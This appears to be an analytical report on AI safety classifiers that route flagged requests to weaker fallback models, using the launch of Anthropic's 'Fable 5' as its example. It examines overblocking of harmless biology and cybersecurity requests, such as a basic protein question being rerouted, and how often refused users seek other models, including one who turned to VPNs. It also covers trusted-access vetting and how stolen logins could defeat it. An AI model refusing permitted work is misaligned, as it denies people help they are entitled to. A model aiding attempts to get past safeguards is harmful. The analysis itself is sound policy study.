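Anthropic's history is consistent with the argument. In 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quoted chief scientist Jared Kaplan as saying the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse. For Fable 5, Anthropic set a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. But Fable 5 was also far more capable than the 2025 models, and Anthropic gave growing capabilities as a reason for broader classifiers, so it is unclear how much the fallback contributed to the decision.

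Anthropic also used the wide margin to release Fable 5 sooner. It wrote in August that the alternative to a very broad biology classifier was to delay general access by weeks or months. The wide margin reduced risk compared with a release behind a narrow classifier, but it also made a more capable model available earlier than waiting would have, with classifiers that can still miss harmful requests.

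### How often do classifiers flag harmless requests?

Most of the figures on false positives come from Anthropic. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, based on early data. That figure covers sessions on all subjects, including the many unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. If 4% of sessions were about biology and the classifier flagged all of them, 96% of sessions would still involve no fallback. The sessions that did fall back also include correct flags, so the figure does not give a false-positive rate.

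Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all requests from biology users blocked. The day after the launch, a journalist asked the model "What is protein?" and was moved to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, the same question received a normal answer.

| Finding | Who reported it | What it covers |
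|---|---|---|
| Over 95% of sessions without fallback | Anthropic, June | Sessions on all subjects |
| Nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions refused | Vals AI, June | Questions in its own tests |
| 9% of questions refused | Artificial Analysis, June | Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge |
| About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Anthropic, August | Its own testing across its products |
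| About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session | Anthropic, September | Claude Code, compared with the previous safeguards |

The results from Vals AI and Artificial Analysis are independent, but they come from test questions. Ordinary users ask easier questions, and fewer about dangerous fields.

In August, Anthropic said the 85% reduction applied to all biology-related fallbacks, but its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. A classifier could achieve the second reduction and still flag researchers as often as before. Researchers still get the fallback, and Anthropic wrote in August that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

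Anthropic also did not publish how many harmful requests the new biology classifier misses. It said it had checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. A developer can reduce false positives by flagging less, so without a miss rate it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

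Part of the improvement in cybersecurity came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic described the result both as 60% fewer false positives and as 60% fewer interventions, but these measures differ because an intervention can be correct. For Fable 5, Anthropic had acknowledged blocking a large fraction of the requests it considered low-risk, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or testing encryption protocols. It also expected the safety margin to block some debugging, log analysis and fixes for known flaws, though it did not intend to block these.

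A more precise classifier strengthens the case for refusing the requests it still flags. If the 1,000 flagged requests in the $50 million example fell to 150 but still included the one malicious request, the break-even harm would fall to about $7.5 million. But the remaining legitimate users might be professionals with more to gain. If the weaker answer were worth $50 to each of them, the break-even harm would rise to about $75 million.

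### Does fallback make overblocking easier to excuse?

When a developer refuses harmless requests, customers soon complain. If a second model gives them a usable answer instead, fewer of them may complain, and the developer has less reason to improve its classifier. The loss of quality is also harder to notice than a refusal, because users who get the weaker answer don't know what the primary model would have written.

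This complaint and the indirect argument both rest on developers accepting more false positives when each one is less disruptive. Accepting more is worthwhile only if the wider margin also catches more harmful requests.

Fable 5's first biology classifier gives the complaint some support. If its replacement still catches what it is meant to catch, most of the original fallbacks added little protection. The broad classifier stayed in place until 7 August, two months after launch, although Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks of that time.

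But Anthropic still faced pressure to improve the system, even with the fallback. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, conceded on launch day that the system might block some harmless requests and said the company was working on it. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions. The restriction was also commercially awkward because Anthropic had promoted the same model for drug discovery.

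A developer could answer the complaint by publishing how many additional harmful and harmless requests the classifier flags with each change to its safety margin. Customers and outside experts can't judge from the share of sessions without fallback whether a wider margin is reasonable, but they could if they knew, for example, that it flagged 100,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

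### What people do after a refusal

A refusal prevents harm only if the malicious user gives up or finds worse help elsewhere. In one case from Anthropic's September report, someone affiliated with a military research institute asked Claude in May 2026 to draft a grant application for work that would make a virus more transmissible. After Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026).

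D can be negative if refused users find a better model. Suppose the fallback would give an intruder a 5% chance of success, but an intruder who is refused goes to a poorly guarded rival model that gives 8%. Refusing then raises the intruder's chance by 3 percentage points. That increase assumes the intruder would have settled for the fallback's answer. Someone who recognises that the answer is poor may go to the rival anyway, and will then have help from both models.

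This one case shows that some users persist after a refusal, but not how often refusals drive people to other models. Such persistence matters most for the harms where a developer would otherwise have the strongest reason to refuse. For those harms, a developer can refuse and also ban the account or warn other companies. Leong reports that Anthropic banned some accounts and shared its findings with the authorities and other AI companies.

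Anthropic also limited some suspicious accounts to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which resembles a fallback for the whole account. This may let the company keep observing someone who would otherwise leave or open a new account, but the person still gets whatever help the older model can give.

Refusals also affect people other than the user. When a software maintainer fixes a flaw, everyone who runs the program is safer. Suppose one in 1,000 of the weaker answers leads to a fix that prevents a break-in that would have cost $100,000. That adds $100 to the average value of an answer and raises the break-even harm in the original example from $50 million to about $1 billion. The same reasoning applies to a biologist whose work leads to a vaccine.

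OpenAI makes a similar case for helping defenders in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which notes that restrictions have "historically created friction for good-faith work". OpenAI expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have strong tools first. It still rerouted suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, so it evidently did not think helping defenders required giving everyone the primary model.

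### Trusted access

A developer can avoid some of this trade-off by checking who the user is. Under trusted access, vetted people or organisations get the primary model with fewer restrictions, and everyone else gets a refusal or a fallback. Carter and Butchello use the term "managed access" in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation.

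Vetting users provides information that a classifier cannot get from the text of a request. Anthropic wrote in July that legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk cybersecurity skills differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It planned to block both kinds of use on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit them to people it could trust.

The existing programmes differ in whom they admit and what they allow:

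- In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security.
- By September 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offered certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams can now also apply for advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.1 and later models.
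- Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for research, while its other safeguards stay on.
- OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before it admits them.

Vetted users still face limits. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme forbids creating malware, stealing data and testing systems without authorisation. OpenAI says its terms for biology research restrict customers to the work described in their approved application, such as vaccine development or public-health research.

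The more legitimate users a developer can vet for trusted access, the stronger the case for refusing everyone else. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 flagged requests in the original example come from people the developer can vet, and that the malicious user is not among them. The vetted users get the better answer. The malicious request is now one of 600 instead of one of 1,000, so p rises and the break-even harm falls from $50 million to about $30 million.

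A malicious user could pass the checks. In the break-in example, the intruder would then get the primary model's full 10 points of uplift instead of the fallback's 3. Scientific credentials are weak evidence of good intentions in biology, since the people in Anthropic's case studies were working scientists and at least one had an institutional affiliation. Someone could also steal a vetted user's login. In 2025, Anthropic was paying outside companies to look for leaked credentials on public forums and black markets.

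Vetting also takes time and leaves people out. Anthropic said in June that some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. By September, it had enrolled its first participants and expected to open enrolment to other scientists soon. But Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so biologists elsewhere still had to use the fallback for dual-use work.

OpenAI lets individual security workers verify their identity, but a programme that admits only institutions excludes students, independent researchers and many volunteers who maintain open-source software. If a developer replaced fallback with refusals for everyone outside such a programme, those people would lose the weaker model's help too.
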